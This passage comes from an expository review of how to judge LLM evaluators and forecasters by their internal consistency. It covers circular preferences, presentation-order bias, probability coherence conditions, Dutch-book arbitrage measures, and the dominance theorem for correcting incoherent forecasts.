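Qwen's lead in stability is clear for the families but negligible for the emergency patients. Neither measure shows which model was right, since a model that ranked patients by age would do well on both. The triage nurses' ratings would have allowed at least a rough test of accuracy.

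Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, compared circular answers with human judgements. Eight programs summarised 30 documents, and four models judged the summaries two at a time. The table shows the results for one of the questions, how well each summary held together. ζ is calculated from the average share of circular triads, and the last column is calculated from the rank correlation between the model's ranking of the eight programs and the human ranking.

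| Judge | Circular triads | ζ | Pairs of programs ranked as humans did, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8% | 0.98 | 22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% | 0.96 | 24 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% | 0.94 | 23 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 4.1% | 0.89 | 15 |

Mistral had the most circular triads and by far the least accurate ranking, as expected if circular answers mark an inaccurate judge. But only 4% of its triads were circular, far below the 25% that coin flips produce, even though it agreed with the human ranking on just 15 pairs, one more than coin flips would average. An examiner who saw only its ζ of 0.89 would have had little reason to worry. Llama had the fewest circular triads but came third in accuracy, though a difference of one or two pairs is too small to mean much. Four judges are too few for these results to be much of a test.

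Gupta and Kumar also tried removing the circles by reversing as few comparisons as possible. Compared with counting wins, this brought Llama's ranking one pair closer to the human ranking, moved GPT-4o-mini's one pair further away, and made no difference to the other two.

The averages hide large differences between documents. Between a third and a half of the documents had at least one circular triad, depending on the judge. On its worst document, Mistral produced 17 circular triads out of 56, more than the 14 that coin flips would produce on average. Gupta and Kumar recommend reporting how violations are distributed across documents and sending documents with many violations to human reviewers.

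The number of circles also depended on what the models were asked to judge. When they judged how fluent the summaries were, as many as two-thirds of the documents produced a circle. Nearly all the summaries were fluent, so most pairs were close. Gupta and Kumar also had the models score each summary from 1 to 5. They then used conformal prediction, a method that uses human scores to work out how wide a range around the model's score must be to contain the human score at least 90% of the time. For fluency, the range covered almost the entire scale, which makes the scores nearly useless. The range was almost as wide for factual consistency with the document, which also produced many circles. Circles may therefore be more useful for identifying questions that a group of judges cannot answer than for deciding which judge to trust.

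### Stability on far pairs

Brocai and Becker argue that the usual measures give too much weight to close pairs. Errors on close pairs are about as likely to favour one item as the other, so they tend to cancel out when a ranking combines many comparisons. Errors on far pairs accumulate because they always lower the best items and raise the worst. In their simulation, every judge agreed with human verdicts on exactly 60% of pairs, but the judges that disagreed mainly on far pairs recovered the true ranking much less well.

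They then tested six small language models on two collections: 200 school texts that teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and 200 student essays with human grades. The models compared each pair in both orders. This gives 12 data points, one for each model on each collection. Ranking accuracy is the correlation between the model's ranking and the human one. The p-values below are corrected for testing five measures at once.

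| Measure | Correlation with ranking accuracy | p |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both orders, far pairs | +0.90 | 0.001 |
| Same verdict in both orders, all pairs | +0.56 | 0.20 |
| Same verdict in both orders, close pairs | +0.25 | 0.89 |
| Share of non-transitive triads | −0.61 | 0.17 |

The correlation of −0.61 is not statistically significant, but that doesn't show there is no relation. With 12 points, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from almost zero to about −0.9, and the p-value before correction was about 0.04. Calculated from the published figures for each set of texts, the correlation is −0.54 for the school texts and −0.77 for the essays. The corresponding values for stability on far pairs are +0.81 and +0.99. Non-transitivity looks like a weaker sign of accuracy than stability on far pairs, but it is probably still of some use.

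A bigger problem with using this result to assess circles is that the share of triads that were actually circular was 0.0% for every model on both collections. Brocai and Becker treated a verdict that changed with the order as a tie, and nearly all their non-transitive triads were of the "too close to call" kind. The −0.61 therefore measures how indecision, rather than circularity, relates to accuracy.

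Gemma-3-4B ranked the school texts about as accurately as GPT-5.4-nano, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69, although 27% of its triads were non-transitive, against 11% for GPT-5.4-nano. Its verdict also changed with the order of the texts for 78% of the pairs, always in favour of the text shown first. Asking in both orders cancelled this bias, and the remaining fifth of the pairs contained enough information to rank the texts. However, the larger Gemma-3-12B, with 8% non-transitive triads, was much more accurate, with a correlation of 0.83.

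### Finding far pairs without human scores

The best predictor in that experiment depends on human scores, which Brocai and Becker used to identify the far pairs. An examiner without an answer key doesn't have those scores. The natural substitute is to fit a Bradley–Terry model to the judge's own answers and call a pair far if the estimated strengths differ a lot.

The verdicts being tested are also used to estimate the strength of each text. If a judge prefers the same text in both orders, those verdicts widen the estimated gap between the two texts, so pairs with large gaps would look stable partly because of how the gap was estimated. The examiner can avoid this by leaving out a pair's own verdicts when estimating its gap.

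The other difficulty, which is harder to avoid, is that estimating gaps from the model's own answers would hide the failures that made the measure informative. Brocai and Becker think that a model answers inconsistently about two texts that humans rank far apart because it rates them as similar. Its own answers would therefore put the pair among the close ones, where inconsistency is excusable. A judge that goes by length would be inconsistent only on texts of similar length, so it would get a perfect score. Stability on pairs that the judge itself rates far apart probably measures its decisiveness more than its accuracy. Brocai and Becker did not test this version of the measure.

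A more promising approach is to build the quality gaps into the items. Feng and colleagues did this with Sage, a set of 650 questions with six answers each. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers for the easy version, while a single model wrote all six for the hard version. The examiner therefore knows, without anyone grading the answers, that the easy version contains more pairs of answers that are far apart in quality. However, Feng and colleagues relied on a leaderboard based on human votes to choose the models.

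But if the examiner is confident that the stronger model wrote the better answer in each pair, it is simpler to count how often the judge picks that answer. Checking stability instead makes sense mainly if the examiner is confident that the answers differ in quality but unsure which is better in each case.

### Scoring judges without labels

Feng and colleagues nevertheless report strong correlations between coherence and accuracy. For each question, 13 language models judged all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, giving 30 verdicts. Their main score is the smallest number of verdicts that must change to get a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. It correlated at 0.88 with the models' error rates on 599 questions for which the preferred answers were known. On LLMBar, a test in which one answer is correct and the other only looks attractive, the correlation was 0.79.

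These figures also mostly reflect presentation order. If a judge's two verdicts on a pair are incompatible, one of them has to change, so the score is at least the number of such pairs. On the easy version, Gemini-2.5-Pro gave incompatible verdicts on 7.2% of pairs, or 1.08 per question, and its score was 1.09, so all other contradictions added about 0.01. For 12 of the 13 models, they added no more than about 0.1. The share of incompatible pairs alone predicted error rates slightly better, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.80. The score may miss some circles, because changing one verdict in an incompatible pair can also break a circle. Still, the result mainly supports asking every question in both orders.

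The choice of judges also matters. Brocai and Becker deliberately chose small models, while the 13 models here ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini-2.5-Pro. Across such a wide range, general ability could improve both coherence and accuracy. The correlation would then be high even if coherence couldn't separate two judges of similar ability, which is what an examiner usually needs to do.

Twenty graduate students judged a sample of the same questions and gave incompatible verdicts on 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones, compared with 7.2% and 25.0% for Gemini-2.5-Pro. The comparison is unfair to the students because different people judged the two orders, so their figures include disagreements between people. On the hard questions, the students' verdicts also needed about 1.5 further changes per question to form a ranking, while no model's verdicts needed more than 0.9. One would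 expect this when several people with different criteria contribute to one set of comparisons.

### Whether more capable models contradict themselves less

Circular answers generally mark an inaccurate judge, but there are many exceptions. Gemini-2.5-Pro had the best overall scores on both versions of Sage, and Llama-3.1-8B and Claude 3 Haiku were among the worst. But Qwen3-4B, a very small model, gave incompatible verdicts less often than GPT-5-Chat (12.6% against 14.3% on easy pairs, and 38.8% against 43.6% on hard pairs). In the collection of long answers mentioned at the start, GPT-4o from 2024 produced fewer cycles than Gemini-2.5 from 2025. Brocai and Becker also cite *TrustJudge* for the finding that inconsistency does not fall steadily as capability rises.

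The trend is clearer within a model family. In all six comparisons that Brocai and Becker's figures allow, the larger model had fewer non-transitive triads, but in two of the six it was no more accurate. On the student essays, Ministral's larger version had about half as many non-transitive triads as the smaller one (3.6% against 7.5%), but its ranking agreed less with the human grades (0.69 against 0.73).

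The subject also matters. In the experiments by Chawla and colleagues, Qwen 3.6 35B broke the rule for a single noisy ranking far less than the older and smaller Qwen 2.5 14B when comparing city populations, but more on the moral dilemmas. More knowledge can settle which city is larger, but it need not reduce the number of moral standards a model draws on.

Scores from different studies are hard to compare. *Aligning with Logic* (2024) proposes checking random sets of K items for contradictions, with the same K for every model, because larger sets are more likely to contain a contradiction. This controls for the number of items but not for how close together they are.

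The choice of check can also change which model looks best. Feng and colleagues had the models score each answer separately, then checked whether the higher-scoring answer also won the direct comparison. On the easy version, it did in 78% of pairs with GPT-5-Chat but only 69% with Gemini-2.5-Pro, which was the most coherent model in direct comparisons. On the hard version, the figures were 42% and 33%.

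*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) describes a similar mismatch in questions of fact. Larger models were more accurate when comparing things by numerical attributes, and the smallest did barely better than chance. But all of them would have done better by comparing the numbers they gave when asked. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate numbers than some much larger models, yet still often chose wrongly. If a model's shortcut ranks the items consistently, counting circular answers will not reveal the problem, but checking the comparisons against the model's own numbers can.

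Better judges may not give fewer circular answers in practice, because the items they compare are also changing and can become harder to tell apart. Brocai and Becker note that close pairs matter more when a leaderboard has to separate leading models of nearly equal quality.

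## Contradictions among probability estimates

A judge can contradict itself about probabilities even if its comparisons are transitive. Suppose that exactly one of five horses, A to E, will win a race, and that a judge rates any group of horses only by its most likely winner. The judge thinks C is most likely to win, followed by A and then B. It rates "A wins" as more likely than "B wins", but rates "A or C wins" and "B or C wins" as equally likely because C is the most likely winner in both groups. These comparisons are transitive because they all follow the same ranking of horses. But they can't all be right, because including C adds the same probability to both groups, so "A or C wins" should still be more likely than "B or C wins".

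### When comparisons fit no probabilities

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti set out conditions that exclude such answers. Konek, in *Comparative Probabilities*, lists five of them for the relation "at least as likely as":

- Non-triviality: a certain event is more likely than an impossible one.
- Non-negativity: every event is at least as likely as an impossible one.
- Transitivity: as in other orderings.
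- Totality: of any two events, at least one is at least as likely as the other.
- Additivity: if C cannot happen together with A or with B, then A is at least as likely as B exactly when "A or C" is at least as likely as "B or C".

The judge at the race violates additivity. Comparisons derived from actual probabilities always meet all five conditions. In 1949 de Finetti conjectured the converse, that any ordering that meets the conditions fits some set of probabilities. Snow (2005) writes in *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement* that de Finetti was answering his friend George Polya, who thought that numbers should play little part in describing beliefs.

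Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg refuted the conjecture in 1959. They constructed an ordering of all 32 events that five basic outcomes can produce. It meets every one of de Finetti's conditions, yet it includes four comparisons that no probabilities fit. In terms of the race, they are:

- "D wins" is more likely than "A or C wins".
- "B or C wins" is more likely than "A or D wins".
- "A or E wins" is more likely than "C or D wins".
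- "A, C or D wins" is more likely than "B or E wins".

The list contains eight different events, each of which appears only once, so these comparisons cannot form a circle. But write a, b, c, d and e for the horses' chances of winning, and they become

d > a + c
b + c > a + d
a + e > c + d
a + c + d > b + e

The left sides of the four comparisons add up to 2a + b + 2c + 2d + e, and so do the right sides. The comparisons cannot all be true, because that total would then have to be greater than itself. Any three could be true together, so an examiner who misses one will find no contradiction.

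*Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders* (2011) notes that this can happen only with five or more outcomes. In 1964 Dana Scott published a simple form of the missing condition. It concerns two equally long lists of events, where each list will contain as many true events as the other whatever happens. Rating every event in one list at least as likely as its counterpart in the other, and some of them more likely, is then incoherent. The ratings for the race break this condition. If A wins, two of the four events on the left come true and so do two on the right, and the counts also match if any other horse wins. Snow explains the mistake in terms of money. Someone who could collect $1 for each true event would choose the left-hand event in all four pairs and expect to do better, although both sets pay the same whichever horse wins.

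*Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) describes Scott's condition as an infinite set of axioms, since the lists can have any length. An examiner can check them all together, because each comparison is a linear inequality and a computer can quickly determine whether some set of probabilities satisfies all the inequalities. Counting circular triads tests only transitivity, so the judge at the race would get a perfect score.

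The alternative to asking forecasters for comparisons is to ask for probabilities. Paleka and colleagues suggest asking for both, to check whether the event a forecaster calls more likely also gets the higher probability, but their own tests use only probabilities.

### Betting against a forecaster

The traditional argument against incoherent probabilities is that someone who bets according to them can be made to lose money for certain. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone assigns a probability of 0.51 to both a statement and its negation. If this person will pay $0.51 for a bet on each that returns $1 if it wins, a bookmaker can sell them both bets for $1.02. Exactly one bet wins, so the buyer is certain to lose two cents. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The argument goes back to Frank Ramsey's "Truth and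 Probability", where it appears only in passing.

De Finetti proved that forecasts for a finite collection of events are coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists against them, as stated in *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026). A search for a Dutch book therefore tests every rule of probability at once. The model isn't going to bet, and the profit only measures how inconsistent its forecasts are, so an examiner can ignore the philosophical dispute over whether a willingness to accept such bets shows irrationality.

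As a measure, however, the profit needs a limit. If the forecaster keeps trading at the same prices, a bettor can repeat the bets for ever, and every contradiction, however tiny, yields an infinite profit. Paleka and colleagues solve this by treating the forecaster as a market maker, a trader who always offers a price but changes it in response to trades. Their measure works like this:

1. Each forecast is the opening price of a bet on that event.
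2. An arbitrageur, meaning someone who looks for a guaranteed profit, moves each price to a new value. Moving a price from p to p′ earns log p′ − log p if the event happens and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't. Either amount can be a loss.
3. For every combination of outcomes that is logically possible, add up the arbitrageur's earnings on all the bets. The smallest total is the guaranteed profit.
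4. Find the new prices that make the guaranteed profit as large as possible. That largest profit is the size of the violation.

The profit is zero if the forecasts are coherent. For an event with forecast p and its negation with forecast q, the calculation has an exact answer, using natural logarithms:

V(p, q) = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The forecaster described at the start gave each of the two main parties a 60% chance of winning the presidency. If we treat one party's win as the negation of the other's, V(0.6, 0.6) = −2 log(2√0.24), or about 0.041. The arbitrageur earns this profit by moving both prices to 0.5. Whichever party wins, the arbitrageur loses log(0.6/0.5) = 0.182 on the winner and gains log(0.5/0.4) = 0.223 on the loser, for a net profit of 0.041.

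If the forecasts are 0.5 and 0.6, V = −2 log(√0.2 + √0.3), or about 0.010, and the best new prices are roughly 0.45 and 0.55. The forecasts' sum exceeds 1 by half as much as before, but the profit is only a quarter as large. For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.51, the profit is 0.0001, so the measure gives little weight to small random variations. Paleka and colleagues count a violation only when the profit reaches 0.01.

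The measure is stricter near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.89 for an event and 0.01 for its negation also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but the formula gives 0.057, more than five times the figure for 0.5 and 0.6. This seems reasonable, because the first forecast implies odds of about 8 to 1 for the event, while the second implies odds of 99 to 1.

Guaranteed profit is also a common unit for measuring violations of different rules. Suppose a forecaster gives A a probability of 0.5, B a probability of 0.8 if A happens, and "A and B" a probability of 0.5. The last figure should be 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Bets on B given A are cancelled if A doesn't happen. The guaranteed profit from these three estimates is 0.010, the same as from giving an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6.

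### Ten rules and a second measure

Paleka and colleagues applied the measure to ten rules. P(B | A) is again the probability of B given that A happens.

| Rule | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(B) if A and B mean the same |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) |
| And | P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B), and no lower than P(A) + P(B) − 1 |
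| Or | P(A or B) is no lower than P(A) or P(B), and no higher than P(A) + P(B) |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B \| A) = P(A and B) |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B \| A) × P(C \| A and B) = P(A and B and C) |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A \| B) × P(B) + P(A \| not B) × P(not B) |

Their second measure, which they call frequentist, compares the forecaster with an honest but imprecise one. Imagine that someone estimates each probability by running a perfect simulation of the world n times and counting how often the event occurs. Such estimates contain random errors with a variance of p(1 − p)/n, so even this forecaster will contradict itself slightly. The measure asks how many standard deviations the observed contradiction lies from what random error would produce on average. For negation, it is

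v = |p + q − 1| / √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. Paleka and colleagues count a violation when v exceeds 0.129, which corresponds to 400 simulations and a 1% chance of a false alarm. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give 0.143 and fail, while 0.5 and 0.59 just pass. The assumption that estimates vary most near 50% has some support. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same pattern in GPT-4's answers to repeated questions, and in people's.

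### Coherence and accuracy in 2024

To compare coherence with accuracy, Paleka and colleagues took 242 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and had a language model write another 1,000 from news articles. All of them concerned events in the summer of 2024, after the models' training data ended. For each rule, they built sets of related questions from both collections, usually 200 sets from the forecasting sites and 300 from the news. They tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's o1-preview. Most models answered both with and without step-by-step reasoning, and counting these separately gave 15 forecasters.

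The table shows how strongly forecasters' average violations correlated with their Brier scores. Lower values are better on both, so a positive correlation means that more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Rule | Arbitrage, sites | Arbitrage, news | Frequentist, sites | Frequentist, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Double conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
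| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| All rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

The two conditional rules predicted accuracy well in every case. Negation, the rule most people would think of first, predicted accuracy on one collection but not the other. The choice of measure mattered a great deal for some rules. For expected evidence on the questions from forecasting sites, one measure gave 0.20 and another gave 0.77.

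These correlations rest on at most 14 forecasters, because Paleka and colleagues excluded any with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. With 14 independent forecasters, a correlation of 0.49 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.81. The interval for negation's correlation of −0.36 would run from −0.75 to 0.21, so there is no good evidence that coherent negations go with bad forecasts. Even the correlation of 0.92 could be as low as 0.76. The real uncertainty is greater, because several of the forecasters were the same model with a different prompt.

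Paleka and colleagues had a good reason to exclude forecasters that did worse than chance. Those forecasters would probably have been incoherent as well as inaccurate, so including them would have made the correlations look better. But an examiner without an answer key cannot apply the same filter, because identifying those forecasters requires known outcomes. The filter would also have removed any forecaster that was coherent but badly wrong, which is the kind an examiner most needs to know about.

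Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that general ability accounts for part of these correlations, as it may for similar ones among judges. For comparison, they used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. The models' error rates on its college-level questions correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 for the forecasting sites and 0.38 for the news. The arbitrage correlations across all rules, 0.62 and 0.49, are hardly better given how few forecasters there were. The correlations for the frequentist measure and the conditional rule look stronger. Picking the best of ten rules after the fact exaggerates that rule's correlation, but the two conditional rules ranked highest in both collections under the arbitrage measure, which is unlikely to be pure luck.

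### Why some rules carry more signal

A forecaster who knows nothing can pass seven of these ten rules by always saying 50%. Paleka and colleagues point this out for negation, paraphrase and expected evidence, and it is also true of consequence, and-or, "and" and "or". For example, and-or requires only that 0.5 + 0.5 equal 0.5 + 0.5. The forecaster fails the other three rules. On "but", the forecast is 0.5 where the other two forecasts add up to 1. On the conditional rule, it is 0.5 where the product of the other forecasts is 0.25, a violation of 0.069. On the double conditional rule, that product is 0.125.

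On the news questions, those three rules have the three highest arbitrage correlations in the table. On the other collection, the two conditional rules again come first and second, though "but" does poorly. A possible explanation is that an unsure model often moves its forecasts towards 50%, which doesn't violate the negation rule but violates the conditional rule by quite a lot. To pass the conditional rule, its forecasts for a combination of events have to be lower than for the events alone, by the right amount. This doesn't explain the whole pattern, because "and" also predicted accuracy fairly well even though the constant forecaster passes it.

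Only some of the rules can detect reversed answers. Earlier sections showed that a judge who gets every comparison backwards produces no circles. If a forecaster reports 1 − p whenever the right answer is p, its probabilities for an event and its negation still add up to 1, and its answers to paraphrased questions still match. But it will usually give a team a higher chance of winning the World Cup than of surviving the group stage, which breaks the consequence rule. Questions about combined events therefore give an examiner some information about whether answers are reversed, which comparisons alone cannot provide.

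No rule can detect the error when a forecaster is certain of one false story. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone who is sure that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster gives every event a probability of 0 or 1, according to whether it happens in the story, and satisfies all ten rules.

A rule also stops being informative once every model obeys it. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini broke the negation rule on more than half of the question pairs in both collections. By late 2025, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reported excellent scores for most models on two simple checks, one for mutually exclusive outcomes and one for outcomes where one implies the other, such as bitcoin above $220,000 and bitcoin above $200,000. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) cites a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 followed the negation rule almost perfectly.

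### Later tests

The models that Paleka and colleagues tested are long out of date, but *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports that forecasting systems still contradict themselves, even though they now compete with human experts. The paper focuses mainly on how to correct these contradictions.

Andrews and Sarkar come closest to repeating the 2024 comparison. They asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, about the next day's return on a stock, given its returns over the previous 60 days. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked in separate conversations about each of the 14 events that one can form from them, such as "in the lowest range" or "not in the lowest range". They kept prices fixed, rather than using a market maker who changes them, and limited the total stake to 1. The largest guaranteed profit is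 then the smallest x for which one could make all the forecasts coherent by moving each by at most x.

In one example, a model put the chance of a small fall at 0.4000, the chance of a small rise at 0.3833, and the chance of one or the other at 0.8167. The last number should equal the sum of the first two, but it is 0.0334 higher. Spreading the correction evenly over the three forecasts moves each by about 0.011, which is also the guaranteed profit from betting against them. At least one of the forecasts was therefore wrong by about 0.011 or more.

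The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, and ranking the models by coherence gave nearly the same order as ranking them by Brier score (a rank correlation of 0.91). Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed significantly in coherence but only 32 in accuracy. An examiner with a limited number of questions may therefore learn which of two models is more coherent long before they can tell from outcomes which is more accurate.

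There is little reason to expect a correlation of 0.91 in other subjects. The next day's return is close to unpredictable, so a good forecast of it mostly stays near the usual frequencies, and forecasts that contradict each other cannot all do that. On a question about an election, forecasters can be wrong in many ways without contradicting themselves. Some of the models had also finished training after the dates they were forecasting. A model that had memorized the outcomes would be both coherent and accurate, which would inflate the correlation.

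Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight questions about two stocks or two days. In some sets, the joint events added up to one of the single events. Probability estimates were more incoherent in these sets than in sets without this connection. This fits the 2024 finding that checking simple rules reveals less incoherence than checking rules about combinations.

GPT-OSS-120B also became much less coherent when the request included an irrelevant remark, especially one from a user whose gut feeling was "around 70%". If that number raises the forecasts for both an event and its negation, they will sum to more than 1. Nearly all the incoherence disappeared when the model saw all 14 events in one request. This is a reason to ask each question separately, because a combined request mainly tests whether the model can make a list of numbers add up. Random variation contributed little to the incoherence,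 since 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions.

Andrews and Sarkar also asked for forecasts about single days two, five and ten years ahead, whose outcomes are not yet known. The average profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times the average for next-day forecasts. This shows that long-range forecasts contradict each other more, but it doesn't measure how much less accurate they are.

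All these correlations compare one model with another. An examiner who has only one model wants to know which of its answers to distrust, and Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested that directly. The questions came with invented records, so that every one had an exact right answer. In one of them, several news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and each source is either careful or careless. The model has to estimate the chance of closure, the chance that a particular source is careful, and the chance of closure in either case. The correct values are 0.307, 0.258, 0.114 if the source is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. They satisfy the expected-evidence rule:

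0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash compared each model's direct answer with the value that its other answers implied. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent of the seven models, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Within every model, the direct answer tended to be further off when the gap was larger, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. The average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as big where the gap was large as where it was small. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because two estimates that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. An examiner can still use the gap to decide which answers to check first.

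Across the seven models, average gap and average error have a rank correlation of about 0.85, calculated from Potash's published figures. This is surprising, because expected evidence was one of the least reliable rules in 2024. The questions may explain the difference. Paleka and colleagues combined events such as the revenue of the space industry and the control of the House of Representatives, where a forecaster can reasonably ignore the condition and give the same number three times. In Potash's questions, the condition changes the answer, and the model has to work out by how much.

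As in the other recent tests, simple checks found almost no contradictions. In at least half of the cases, each model's probabilities for the possible explanations summed to within 0.02 of 1. To see whether the remaining contradictions were just noise, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large gaps on average, but GLM's mostly varied with the wording, whereas many of Gemini's persisted. Averaging several answers would help with contradictions that vary with the wording, but not with those that persist.

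Even when Gemini's direct and implied answers nearly agreed, its direct answers were off by an average of 0.41 on the log-odds scale, which is the difference between 50% and 60%. Some of this error comes from the wording of the questions. Many used words such as "usually" instead of numbers, so the right answer depended on the number Potash had in mind.

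## Correcting contradictory forecasts

An examiner can always remove a contradiction among forecasts by changing some of the numbers. There are usually many ways to do this, and not all of them bring the forecasts closer to the truth. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who assigns a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. Winning by at least 5% implies winning by at least 1%, so it cannot be more likely. The examiner could raise the 0.40 to 0.50, lower the 0.50 to 0.40, or change both to 0.45.

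### The dominance theorem

The table gives the total squared error of the two forecasts, before and after each repair, for everything that can happen.

| Result | Original (0.40 and 0.50) | Both 0.45 | Both 0.50 | Both 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins by at least 5% | 0.61 | 0.605 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Wins by at least 1% but less than 5% | 0.61 | 0.505 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Does not win by 1% | 0.41 | 0.405 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

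All three repairs make the forecasts coherent, but only changing both to 0.45 is certain to lower the total. Raising only the 0.40 increases the total if the candidate doesn't win by 1%, and lowering only the 0.50 increases it if the candidate wins by 5%.

According to the dominance theorem, any incoherent set of forecasts about a finite list of events can be replaced with a coherent set that has a lower total penalty whatever happens. Any alternative to a coherent set has a higher penalty in at least one possible outcome. De Finetti proved this for squared error. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce used a similar theorem to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Unlike the Dutch book argument, his argument doesn't involve bets.

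Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved the theorem for all continuous scoring rules that are "proper", which means that forecasters minimise their expected penalty only by stating the probability they believe. Squared error is proper. Someone who believes that an event has a 0.6 chance expects a penalty of 0.24 for saying 0.6 and 0.2425 for saying 0.65. Absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome, is not proper, because the same person expects a penalty of 0.48 for saying 0.6 and 0.47 for saying 0.65. The guarantee also fails under absolute error. In the election example, changing both forecasts to 0.45 would lower the total penalty only if the candidate won by at least 1% but less than 5%.

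Predd and colleagues assumed that the total penalty is the sum of separate penalties for each event. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) replaces this assumption with much weaker conditions.

### The geometry behind it

The proof for squared error can be shown almost entirely in a drawing. The horizontal axis is the forecast for a win by at least 1%, and the vertical axis is the forecast for a win by at least 5%. If 1 means that an event happens and 0 means that it doesn't, the possible results are the points (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0). The point (0, 1) is impossible because a win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%.

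Any coherent pair of forecasts is a weighted average of these three points, with the probabilities of the three results as weights. The coherent pairs therefore fill the triangle with these points as corners, and the original pair, (0.40, 0.50), lies just outside it. A pair's total squared error is its squared distance from the corner for the result that occurs.

Projection replaces the forecasts f with g, the nearest point of the triangle, which here is (0.45, 0.45). Now draw a line through g at right angles to the path from f to g. The whole triangle must lie on this line or beyond it. If any part of the triangle were on the near side, one could start at g, move a little towards that part, and get closer to f, although g is already the closest point. So for every corner v, the angle at g between f and v is at least 90 degrees, and by Pythagoras

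|f − v|² ≥ |f − g|² + |g − v|²

Whichever corner is true, projection lowers the total squared error by at least |f − g|², the squared distance that the forecasts moved. In the example this is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005, which is exactly the gain in two of the table's three rows. The same argument works with more events, which add dimensions to the drawing. For other proper scoring rules, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a generalization called a Bregman divergence, for which the same inequality holds. The arbitrage measure is the version for logarithmic penalties, where the guaranteed profit equals the guaranteed improvement in the score.

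The inequality holds for every point of the triangle, not just the corners. The true probabilities, whatever they are, must lie in the triangle because they are coherent, so projection always brings the set of forecasts closer to them. For instance, if the true probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, the squared distance from the forecasts to the truth falls from 0.04 to 0.025.

### What the guarantee leaves out

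In that last case the 0.40 was exactly right, and projection made it less accurate. The guarantee covers the total error of the set, so an individual forecast can get worse. If the candidate fails to win by 1%, the squared error of the forecast that started at 0.40 rises from 0.16 to 0.2025. The total still falls because the error of the other forecast drops from 0.25 to 0.2025. Yuan and colleagues point out that any projection that ignores which forecast is better runs this risk. Someone who needs only one of the two forecasts may be better off leaving it uncorrected.

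The gain can also be tiny. If the forecasts for an event and its negation add up to 1 + d, projection moves each by d/2 and lowers their average squared error by d²/4, whether or not the event occurs. For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, the reduction is 0.0025. Good forecasting systems have Brier scores of around 0.15, so even an obvious contradiction may account for very little of a forecaster's error. Projection also doesn't change forecasts that are wrong but coherent.

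### Correcting one rule at a time

Paleka and colleagues turned their arbitrage measure into a correction method called ArbitrageForecaster. To answer a question, the program generates a related one, such as its negation, and gets the model's forecasts for both. It then treats the forecasts as market prices, calculates where an arbitrageur would move them, and returns the new value for the original question. When the related question is a paraphrase, the result is the average of the two forecasts on the log-odds scale.

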